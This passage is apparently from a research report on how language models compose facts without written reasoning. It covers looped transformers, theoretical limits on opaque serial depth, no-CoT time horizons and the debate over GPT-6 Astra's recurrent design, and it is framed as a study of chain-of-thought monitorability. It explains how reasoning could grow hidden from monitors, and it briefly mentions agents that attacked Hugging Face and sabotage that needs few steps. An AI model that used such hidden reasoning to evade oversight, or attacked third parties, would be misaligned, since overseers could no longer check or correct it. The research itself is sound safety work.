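The standard model could use an unpractised fact for the first hop but not for the second, because its upper layers had not learned the fact. When the model is given "Russ, spouse, birthplace", it has worked out Hay by about layer 5, so layers 6 to 8 have to look up Hay's birthplace. But when the model learned the single fact "Hay, birthplace, Showing", it could start from the written name at layer 1. Its lower layers learned to find Showing, and its upper layers learned only to output it.

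Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers stopped the upper layers from attending to the position holding the entity. The model still answered most single-fact questions, but its two-hop accuracy fell to almost zero. In the second, they gave the upper layers extra training on the unpractised facts, presenting each entity as a hidden state from the middle of the network instead of a written name. The model then did much better on the two kinds of question it had failed, although it had not been trained on any two-hop examples containing those facts.

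This may also explain why forcing the order didn't help Llama 3 8B. Its later layers learned Hay's birthplace from text that contained the name "Hay", but in the two-hop question they had to identify Hay from the earlier layers' output for "Russ's spouse". The second fact has to be in a late enough layer, and that layer has to be able to retrieve it from the earlier layers' representation of the bridge entity.

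If a standard transformer needs a fact in both its lower and upper layers, learning to answer two-hop questions should take up more of its capacity. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, supports this. It finds that transformers seem to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but not when they write out the steps.

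### Running the same layers twice

The looped model in the table uses the same weights for its bottom four and top four layers. The layers that store Hay's birthplace therefore run again after the model has identified Hay, and the model doesn't need a second copy of the fact.

Sharing weights also makes the model represent an entity in a similar way whether it reads the entity's name or infers the entity. The researchers compared the representation of an inferred entity at layer 5 with that of the same entity as a written token at layer 1. The cosine similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

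An appendix reports a lower score, about 60%, for the looped model when both facts were unpractised. Looped models with more layers did better, which may account for the difference. Two looped models were also tested on real facts from Wikidata, written as ordinary sentences. They scored 74% and 79% when only the second fact was unpractised, and 62% and 66% when both were.

Looping doesn't always work. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested a standard transformer and a looped one on questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example. Both models answered almost none correctly. A likely reason for the different result is that each entity in the earlier experiment had 20 facts, nearly all of them practised in two-hop questions. Even when a particular fact hadn't been used in those questions, the model had seen its bridge entity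 there with other facts.

Zhang and Chen then built looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as if it were a written token. Two of the three versions answered nearly all the questions when trained only to predict the answer. But when the models were trained on every token of a text, as language models normally are, accuracy rose and then fell. The models retained both facts but could no longer carry out the second hop. A looped design can therefore make two-hop reasoning possible, but ordinary training may not produce or preserve it.

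### Practice at combining facts

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied the effect of practice in ordinary language. They wrote biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend, an enemy, and details such as a birthday, university and employer. A typical two-hop question asks for the birthday of someone's friend.

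They divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group, and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on everyone's biography. For the exposed group only, they added text that combined facts about two people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested them on everyone else. The table gives two-hop accuracy for some of the nine kinds of added text.

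| Text added for the exposed group | Exposed people | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Database-style entries that don't name the friend | 71% | 1% |
| All of these, plus database-style entries that name the friend | 76% | 1% |

Text that named the friend did not help on its own, perhaps because it never required the model to work out who the friend was. The models also failed on every three-hop question type, even for exposed people, scoring 1% to 2%.

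Forgetting doesn't explain the failure on two-hop questions about held-out people, although some models forgot many single facts about them. One model with a more modern, Llama-style design correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about held-out people but only 1% of the two-hop ones.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure during pretraining is necessary for latent multi-hop reasoning, but their results support a narrower claim. The held-out people in their data had only other held-out people as friends, so both facts in every test question were unpractised. The eight-layer model described above also failed when both facts were unpractised, but it succeeded when only the first was. Karmim and colleagues tested GPT-2 models of up to 774 million parameters. They leave open whether related facts that appear together in ordinary long documents could provide the same practice.

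The 76% score for exposed people is also weak evidence of reasoning. Those questions did not appear in fine-tuning, but the models had already seen facts about the same people combined during pretraining. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

Models may form such associations even from facts they learned separately. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) found that small models could answer new two-hop questions after a minor change to their training data. The change added examples in which the model reads the name of a bridge entity and repeats it. This teaches the model that "Hay" as an answer and "Hay" as an input are the same entity.

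To see how this works, they analysed a one-layer model that adds up a score from each token in the question:

score(y) = W(a, y) + W(r₁, y) + W(r₂, y)

In this formula, a is the starting entity, r₁ and r₂ are the two relations, y is a possible answer, and W is a table of learned scores. The relations mostly determine the type of answer, such as a person or a city. To pick Showing over other cities, the model therefore needs a high value of W(Russ, Showing), although no training example requires one.

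The repetition examples supply it indirectly. They give Hay a high score for "Hay", and the birthplace fact gives Hay a high score for "Showing". The marriage fact gives Russ a high score for "Hay". Training favours tables in which rows share a common structure, so Russ's row becomes similar to Hay's and also gains a high score for "Showing".

The model then goes from Russ to Showing in a single step. Because the facts are invented, the model can't have memorized this pairing from text, but training could still build it from the separate facts. Lin and colleagues found similar direct links in larger fine-tuned language models when they answered two-hop questions correctly. A monitor would see no intermediate step in either case. But direct links may not extend well to more complicated reasoning. In the small models, accuracy was nearly perfect with one type of first relation and fell steadily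 as the researchers added more types.

### Why natural facts combine more easily

The eight-layer model's results may explain why Llama 3 8B succeeded when one fact was natural. The natural fact always came second, and Llama had probably seen it in many contexts during pretraining, including some that required combining it with other facts. The small model also succeeded when only the second fact was practised. When both facts were invented, Llama had practised neither.

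The model combined only about three in ten of the pairs it knew. Shi traces much of this problem to the way fine-tuning teaches the first fact. In these experiments, a model learned, for example, that a person had become a citizen of Japan, and then had to name the head of state of that person's country. The second fact was always natural. The table compares accuracy on 213 such questions with accuracy on the same chains before the change.

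| Model | Original facts | New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | New fact, Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could state the person's new country. But in Qwen2.5, the hidden state at the end of a phrase like "the country she is a citizen of" was no closer to the model's usual representation of the new country than before fine-tuning. The model had not learned to represent the new country as the person's in the layers that the second hop uses.

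Shi's method adds a term to the training loss that corrects this:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the country, and e is the original model's hidden state when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The loss is zero when the two match. A second term keeps the representations of other people's countries unchanged. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

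In a more direct test, Shi took models trained by ordinary fine-tuning and other existing methods, and replaced only the hidden state for the country. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%, so the second hop still worked when it received the right input. Unlike in the tests with fictional people, the new fact here had to replace an old one that could interfere with it. But Shi reports that the method also improves results on the test with fictional people and natural second facts.

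Together, these experiments explain most of the contrast between invented and natural facts. For the first hop, the model has to represent the bridge entity in a form that later layers can use, which fine-tuning often fails to teach. For the second hop, those layers have to look up the next fact from that representation, which seems to require practice. Natural facts are more likely to meet both conditions because they appear in many contexts in the training data. Hay appeared in only two facts, which may have been too few for the model to form a stable representation of Hay.

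A natural fact may not have had this practice. Uneven practice may be why the models that Yang and colleagues tested did so much better on country questions than on year questions. Newer models have improved on year questions, but nobody outside the developers can check whether this comes from more practice, greater size or a change in design.

If this explanation is right and the second fact is the one that needs practice, a model should do worse at combining a natural first fact with an invented second one than an invented first fact with a natural second one. Balesni and colleagues did not test this, though they point to an experiment of that kind by Jiahai Feng. They also say they have no good explanation of their own for why natural facts behave differently.

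## Theory: how many steps fit before the first written word

Training affects whether a model can use a fact for the second hop. But even an ideally trained model has a fixed number of layers, and a lookup that depends on an earlier answer has to wait for that answer. If a model has L layers and each lookup takes m of them, one forward pass can chain at most

k = ⌊L / m⌋

dependent lookups, where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose a model has 48 layers and each lookup takes 12. It could identify a song's singer by layer 12, the singer's mother by layer 24, her birthplace by layer 36 and the country containing it by layer 48. A fifth lookup, such as the country's capital, would not fit.

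These figures are only illustrative, because real lookups don't all take the same number of layers. In the models Biran and colleagues tested, the answer to a two-hop question first appeared, on average, about 4 to 9 layers after the bridge entity.

If the model writes down the country, the next pass starts at layer 1 and has room for four more lookups. Writing N intermediate tokens gives it N + 1 passes and room for up to k(N + 1) lookups. A longer prompt doesn't have this effect, because information still passes through at most L layers before the model writes a token.

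### What one forward pass can compute

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), proving that one forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if a circuit of simple gates can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, so the layers can be very wide. The circuit can also count, using gates that test whether most of their inputs are 1.

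The proof assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and that its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the way transformers process all positions at once. This parallelism makes training at a huge scale practical, and they expect any design that scales this well to have similar restrictions.

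In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can solve problems that no single pass can solve if it can write enough intermediate tokens. The number of tokens grows polynomially with the input's length.

The claim that particular problems cannot be solved in a single pass usually depends on unproved conjectures. For example, theorists believe but have not proved that TC⁰ excludes the problem of deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, but it does not resolve these conjectures. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result concerns circuits that add and multiply and provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity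 classes.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the limit in small transformers trained from scratch. Their main task is equivalent to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations and naming the final one. The order of the rotations matters, so the model can't find the answer by counting how often each occurs. Models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. Without writing anything down, a two-layer model kept track for about 8 rotations, a four-layer model for about 30 and an eight-layer model for about 110, however long the list was.

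### Why a chain in the prompt takes fewer layers

A four-layer model that gets through 30 rotations must handle more than one rotation per layer. This is possible because the prompt lists all the rotations at the start, so the model can combine neighbouring rotations into larger ones before computing the object's orientation at that point in the list.

The same trick works for a chain of facts. Suppose the prompt says that Ann reports to Ben, Ben to Cara, Cara to Dev and Dev to Eve. In one round, the model can work out that Ann's boss's boss is Cara and, at another position, that Cara's boss's boss is Eve. In the next round, it joins these two results and gets from Ann to Eve. Each round doubles the number of links that a result covers, so a chain of h links takes only

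rounds = ⌈log₂ h⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If each round takes 12 layers, the illustrative 48-layer model has time for four rounds and can follow 16 links, instead of the four it could manage one at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a general version of this in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer can decide whether two points in a graph are connected, and can track a changing state such as the object's orientation. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every length. But the number needed grows slowly, because doubling the length of a chain adds only one round.

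This shortcut may not work for recalled facts. To join "the capital of Texas is Austin" to the rest of the chain in advance, the model would have to recall it before identifying the state as Texas. It could perhaps recall all 50 state capitals at different positions and pick one later, but it could hardly recall the mother of every singer. A chain of recalled facts therefore has to run mostly in order, because each lookup needs the result of the previous one.

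This may help explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on Greenblatt's four-hop questions when the prompt contained the facts. Difficulty recalling the facts at all could also be part of the reason.

### What filler tokens can and cannot add

The theoretical argument about filler tokens comes from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024). The filler, such as a row of dots, is fixed in advance, so it cannot carry an intermediate result back to layer 1. It gives the model more positions to compute at, but not more layers.

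Extra positions help when a problem splits into independent parts. To find out whether any three numbers in a list of 20 add up to zero, a model can check 1,140 combinations independently, and with more positions it can check more of them at the same time. Extra positions don't help with lookups that depend on one another.

Merrill and Sabharwal later proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Their proof uses an idealized form of attention, in which each position attends equally to the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that results of this kind hold for several types of attention and model widths, as long as the model has enough memory at each position to tell positions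 apart.

In the orientation experiments, replacing the written chain with filler reduced accuracy from 100% to 1.5–1.9%, which is what guessing among 60 orientations would give. So these models needed the content of the chain, and the extra positions alone did not help.

The gains from filler on two-hop questions are consistent with the theory, because two lookups may already fit within the layers. The extra positions could let a model look up facts about several possible bridge entities at once, though nobody has shown that this happens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler raised the scores of two open models only when it came between the question and the answer. The theory predicts this, because filler positions before the question receive no information from it and so can't help much.

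A model also has to learn to use the extra positions. In one experiment, Pfau and colleagues trained models on a mixture of filler examples and written chains adapted to each problem. With filler, these models did no better than the baseline on inputs of length 12 and 14.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer adds depth without writing anything. If F is a block of m layers and h is the set of residual stream vectors at all positions, the model computes

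h(i + 1) = F(h(i)), for i = 0 to r − 1

The output of the block's last layer goes back into its first layer, and the same weights process it again. After r passes through the block's m layers, the vectors have gone through r × m layers. Some designs also have ordinary layers that run once, before and after the loop.

The illustrative 48-layer model has room for eight dependent lookups of 12 layers each if it runs all its layers twice, and twelve if it runs them three times.

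Whether looping layers makes a model deeper depends on the model that the looped one replaces. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give the example of replacing a 120-layer model with 60 layers that run twice, which leaves the depth about the same. They also point out that OpenAI's statement comparing GPT-6 Astra's depth with GPT-4's is consistent with Astra being two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

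A fixed number of loops doesn't take a model outside TC⁰, since it is equivalent to a fixed number of extra layers. Looping can do so only if the number of loops grows with the input's length. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes filler as extra workspace and looping as extra sequential depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with enough filler and a number of loops proportional to (log n)ᵈ, where n is the input's length, can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. This larger class allows circuit depth to grow at the same rate as the number of loops.

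### Measuring opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the number of elementary operations along the longest path that passes through no readable token. This is a less crude way to compare designs than counting layers, because a layer in one model may do much more computation than a layer in another. Each operation may take at most two inputs. Adding four numbers therefore has a depth of two, because the model can add two pairs in parallel and then add the results. Adding n numbers has a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉.

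They calculated this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the 27-billion-parameter version and a text of T tokens, the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

At the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, the total depth is 11,662, and text length accounts for only 340 of that. Even filler up to that length would therefore add only about 3% to the depth. The model could take far fewer reasoning steps than this total, because a single fact lookup involves many elementary operations.

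Other designs allow much greater depth. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the residual stream vector, T is the number of tokens and N is the number of latent steps.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent chain of thought, which feeds a hidden vector back in place of each written token | N × L × (log T + log D) |
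| Memory of unreadable vectors that persists between queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard transformer, using slightly different elementary operations:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

For a model with 48 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this measure comes to 48 × 82, or 3,936. Looping the whole model twice would double it to 7,872, and a thousand steps of continuous latent reasoning would raise it to about 3.9 million. No open model that writes its chain of thought exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Switching to latent reasoning would therefore raise the measure much more than years of ordinary scaling.

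These figures depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the information passed between steps counts as readable. If it doesn't, the depth is up to about 48 times as great, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

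Sheffield and colleagues propose counting tokens as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material humans can understand, and if developers have neither added outputs that humans can't understand nor made the model treat its tokens as another kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before training a model, when it is still easy to choose another design.

The measure doesn't capture most of what happens in later training. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, its tokens still count as readable. Training a model to do several formerly written steps in one pass doesn't change the model's depth either, although it leaves a monitor with less to read. The measure can also give figures that are too high. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition, because the figure comes from long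 series of operations that involve very little computation.

### What these bounds leave open

A depth bound is an upper limit on what a model could do, and a trained model may do much less. He et al. gave the orientation task to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and listed the effect of each rotation in the prompt. With its full chain of thought, the model correctly answered 62% of questions with four rotations. Without a chain of thought, it scored at most 3% at every length from 4 to 16 rotations.

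He and colleagues present this as the fall to chance that their theory predicts. But without writing out the steps, the model did just as badly on a version of the task where their order doesn't matter, which a single pass can in principle solve at any length. Its failure therefore reflects what it had learned more than how many layers it had.

When He and colleagues trained the small models to write down only every k-th orientation, the models stayed at chance for every k above 1. Limited depth cannot explain the failures at small values of k, because a four-layer model could track about 30 rotations in one pass when its training gave it the correct orientation at every position.

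For most practical tasks, nobody knows how much sequential work is necessary. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, replacing the written chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Some of those problems may need more sequential steps than fit in one pass, but the models may not have learned to solve others without writing out the steps.

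The same uncertainty applies to harmful tasks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning actions when each one changes the situation for the next. This suggests that a model would struggle to make a long, intricate plan in one pass. But the theorem concerns problems that grow without limit, whereas a particular act of sabotage has a fixed size and may need only a few steps.

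Even when a task is too deep for one pass, the theory guarantees only that the model must write tokens that carry the missing steps. He et al. note that their theorems don't require the chain to be faithful or readable by humans, so a monitor could have the whole chain and still not understand it.

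## How much frontier models can do without written reasoning

To measure how much models can do without written reasoning, evaluators turn it off and set tasks that take people anywhere from a few seconds to several hours. They report the result as a no-CoT time horizon, usually at a 50% success rate. A model with a three-minute horizon answers immediately and correctly solves about half of the tasks that would take a person three minutes.

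### Measuring a no-CoT time horizon

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Their 43 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related subjects such as reasoning about scheming. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from reasoning in writing before answering.

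Each question also needed a human time, the average time a person takes to answer it with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 some measured times and had it estimate the others. The trend across models stayed roughly the same when the researchers used only measured times.

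They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + a ln t)))

Here t is the human time, p(t) is the model's success rate on tasks of that length, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. The slope a is negative because models do worse on longer tasks. The success rate is 50% where b + a ln t = 0, so the 50% horizon is

t₅₀ = e^(−b/a)

The horizon at 80% follows from the same curve:

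t₈₀ = t₅₀ × e^(1.386/a)

where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2. If a is −0.5, the 80% horizon is 16 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model that solves half of all three-minute tasks would then reach 80% only on tasks that take a person about 11 seconds. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do reliably.

As a second measure of difficulty, the researchers counted how many reasoning tokens o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed for each question. The model tried each question eight times, and they used its shortest successful attempt. This measure doesn't depend on how long people take, but it excludes any question that o3-mini never solved.

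By these measures, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. From GPT-2 onwards, the time horizon doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). An earlier study by Kwa and colleagues at the evaluator METR found that when models can reason in writing, their horizon on software tasks doubles about every 182 days. The two trends diverge after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning.

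Ward and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it. The true figure could be higher because reasoning models rarely have to answer in a few tokens, and better prompts might improve their performance. However, some of the questions test factual recall, so a rising horizon partly reflects better memory. The horizon also measures only what models can do without written reasoning, and some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

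### GPT-6 Astra

AISI reported a much larger jump on 2 December 2026, in a blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, and a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI had tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are.

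Astra's result may be inflated by contamination, which occurs when test problems, or close copies of them, are in a model's training text, so that the model can remember an answer instead of working it out. AISI gave this warning in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), alongside its first estimate for Astra of about 30 minutes, and said it had had little time for testing. Competition problems are especially likely to be in training text because people publish and discuss the solutions online. If AISI used the same problems for its later estimate of 40 minutes, contamination may have inflated that estimate too.

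An independent test suggests that contamination is not the whole explanation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 of the benchmarks that Ward and colleagues used. Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Leaked mathematics problems could not have produced its other gains over GPT-5.5, which included a rise from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual patterns, and from 44% to 100% on questions about cause and effect. Overall, Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

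The scores were hard to convert into a time horizon because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. There were so few tasks it usually failed that the fitted curve was nearly flat. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the 50% horizon was 2.5 hours and the 80% horizon was one minute. The confidence interval for the 50% horizon started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper bound.

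The researchers tried two ways around this. They first added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. They then used only the real data and removed the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied, which gave about nine minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

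One commenter objected to the imaginary benchmarks because nobody knows that Astra would score zero on every task longer than two hours, and the real data would be compatible with a success rate above 50% on tasks of two to four hours. The commenter concluded only that Astra's horizon, if it has a well-defined one, is probably above eight minutes. The objection is fair for the upper end of the range, which depends almost entirely on the assumed failures.

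Using data up to April 2026, Ward and colleagues had projected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, so even nine minutes would be ahead of their projection. If Astra's horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, the horizon doubled two to four times in about five months, while the earlier trend predicted one doubling a year. The size of this jump is very uncertain because the interval for GPT-5.5 is also wide, from under a minute to about an hour. Astra's higher scores on the same questions are firmer evidence of improvement.

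### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improve models' ability to answer without written reasoning. A base model is the result of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, it is

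perplexity = e^(−(1/N) Σ ln p(i))

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and developers have spent years trying to reduce it.

Lower perplexity might go along with more unwritten reasoning because people leave out steps when they write. If a news story mentions a lawmaker from Dallas who drove to the state capital, a later sentence may name Austin without explaining that Dallas is in Texas. During pretraining, a model has to predict "Austin" in one forward pass, and it does this better if it can work out the missing step internally. Each such improvement lowers perplexity a little, and the model can later use the same skill to answer a question without writing out its reasoning.

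The OpenAI researchers used two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, but conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as developers scale them up.

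*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by draganover, collects further evidence that models with lower base-model perplexity have stronger no-CoT abilities. Draganover asks all frontier developers to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders struggle to measure this because they can't always turn off a model's reasoning. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, draganover dealt with this problem for Claude models by leaving out any model that reasoned on more than 10% of the samples and counting any remaining sample with reasoning as wrong.

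The post also includes a check on 25 open-weight models. But a correlation across models, even a strong one, doesn't show that lower perplexity itself helps models answer without written steps. Models with lower perplexity are usually also larger, newer and trained on more data, and any of these could help. OpenAI could separate the causes more easily because it can train models that differ in only one respect.

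### What the two fits imply about architecture

OpenAI included Astra when it fitted a line relating perplexity to no-CoT ability, and Astra appears to be on the trend. According to Barlark, draganover refitted the line without Astra. Astra then scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 8 standard deviations above it on another.

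An invented example shows how one model can make this much difference. Suppose four models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, doubling with each equal drop in perplexity, and a fifth model, one step further along, has a horizon of 64 minutes. A line fitted to the logarithms of the first four horizons predicts 16 minutes for the fifth model, so its actual horizon is four times as long as predicted. Fitting the line to all five models raises the prediction to about 37 minutes, and the fifth model's horizon is then less than twice as long as predicted.

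The fit that includes Astra suggests that perplexity explains most of Astra's ability, while the fit that excludes it suggests that something else contributed a lot. The second fit is the better test of whether Astra is unusual, because Astra's own results don't affect the baseline it is compared with.

Looping is an obvious candidate for the extra contribution, because it gives a model more serial computation per token and OpenAI found in its own study that some architectural changes help. But neither fit identifies the cause, and GPT-6.2 Astra may also differ from earlier models in its training data or reinforcement learning. Contamination could have raised its score on one of the benchmarks, though it would have to affect a second benchmark to explain Astra's result. The number of standard deviations also calls for caution, because even a modest departure from the line will produce a very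 large number if the earlier models happen to lie very close to it.

The refit is decent evidence that perplexity is not the only thing that matters, but weaker evidence that looping explains the rest. Settling whether it does would require comparing a looped and an unlooped model with the same training and perplexity.

If perplexity fully explained no-CoT ability, developers could predict a new model's ability from its pretraining results. Using perplexity, draganover estimates that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks without CoT that take people 25 minutes (range 15 to 50), and that models will manage hour-long tasks in 2027 if the trend continues. Astra is above the line, which suggests that such predictions could be much too low for a model with a new design. It also means that holding perplexity steady would not necessarily stop no-CoT ability from growing.

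### The dispute over recurrent depth

The argument about Astra's design began before these fits existed, in early September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looping, in part of the model. The report alarmed many safety researchers. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, whose multi-hop tests appear earlier, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning.

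Kahn (2026) collected other reactions for *Fortune* in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on models' chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

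Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring and had worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. He and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay readable. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons other than changes in architecture. In another post, he warned that confused reporting could start "a race into unmonitorability", presumably because competitors might loosen their standards if they believed OpenAI had given up.

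Looping a model's layers a few times adds no more serial computation than extra layers would. OpenAI's defenders are right about this, and some of the alarm came from treating looping as a completely new kind of computation. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed to Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs the same 22 layers twice and so is about as deep as a 44-layer model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* likewise argues that a 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model.

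OpenAI's statement about depth did not address Greenblatt's more specific worry that Astra might have a configurable number of loops, currently set low, that OpenAI could easily increase. Greenblatt therefore asked whether there was a ready way to run Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether its opaque reasoning was already above the trend.

An ordinary transformer has a fixed depth, so to make it deeper a developer has to add layers, which take more compute throughout training. A looped model can do most of its training with few loops and use more of them afterwards. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has run with up to 64 loops, although its training rarely used that many.

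But more loops don't always help. A literature summary by Claude Fable, quoted in the same post, describes another design that got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. It also reports that Loopie, the largest looped model in published research, uses only two. The post guesses that Astra uses three or four, based on Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4. Published research therefore gives little reason to expect that OpenAI could improve Astra by running it with dozens of loops, but this remains possible because nobody has published a direct test on a frontier model.

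Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Several experts told Kahn they feared that OpenAI's decision would make looping normal, and that competitors would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, raised this problem in a reply to Pachocki, asking people to consider what could follow even if OpenAI went no further.

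Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. The paper recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI published such results for Astra, and they showed that monitorability had fallen. The disagreement is mostly about how much the architecture contributed to the decline.

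OpenAI's November study supports Pachocki's claim that monitoring would get harder without any change in architecture, because falling perplexity alone increases what models can do without written reasoning. But the study also lists architecture among the causes, and draganover's refit suggests that the answer to Greenblatt's second question is yes. Pachocki may well be right about the long-term trend but have understated how much Astra's design contributed to the 2026 jump.

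### From mathematics to composing facts and planning

The 40-minute figure is for competition mathematics, where Astra is unusually strong. The table shows the median estimate of its 50% horizon on some other tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.5 score | Astra score | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions | 56% | 54% | 2.6 hours |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
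| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
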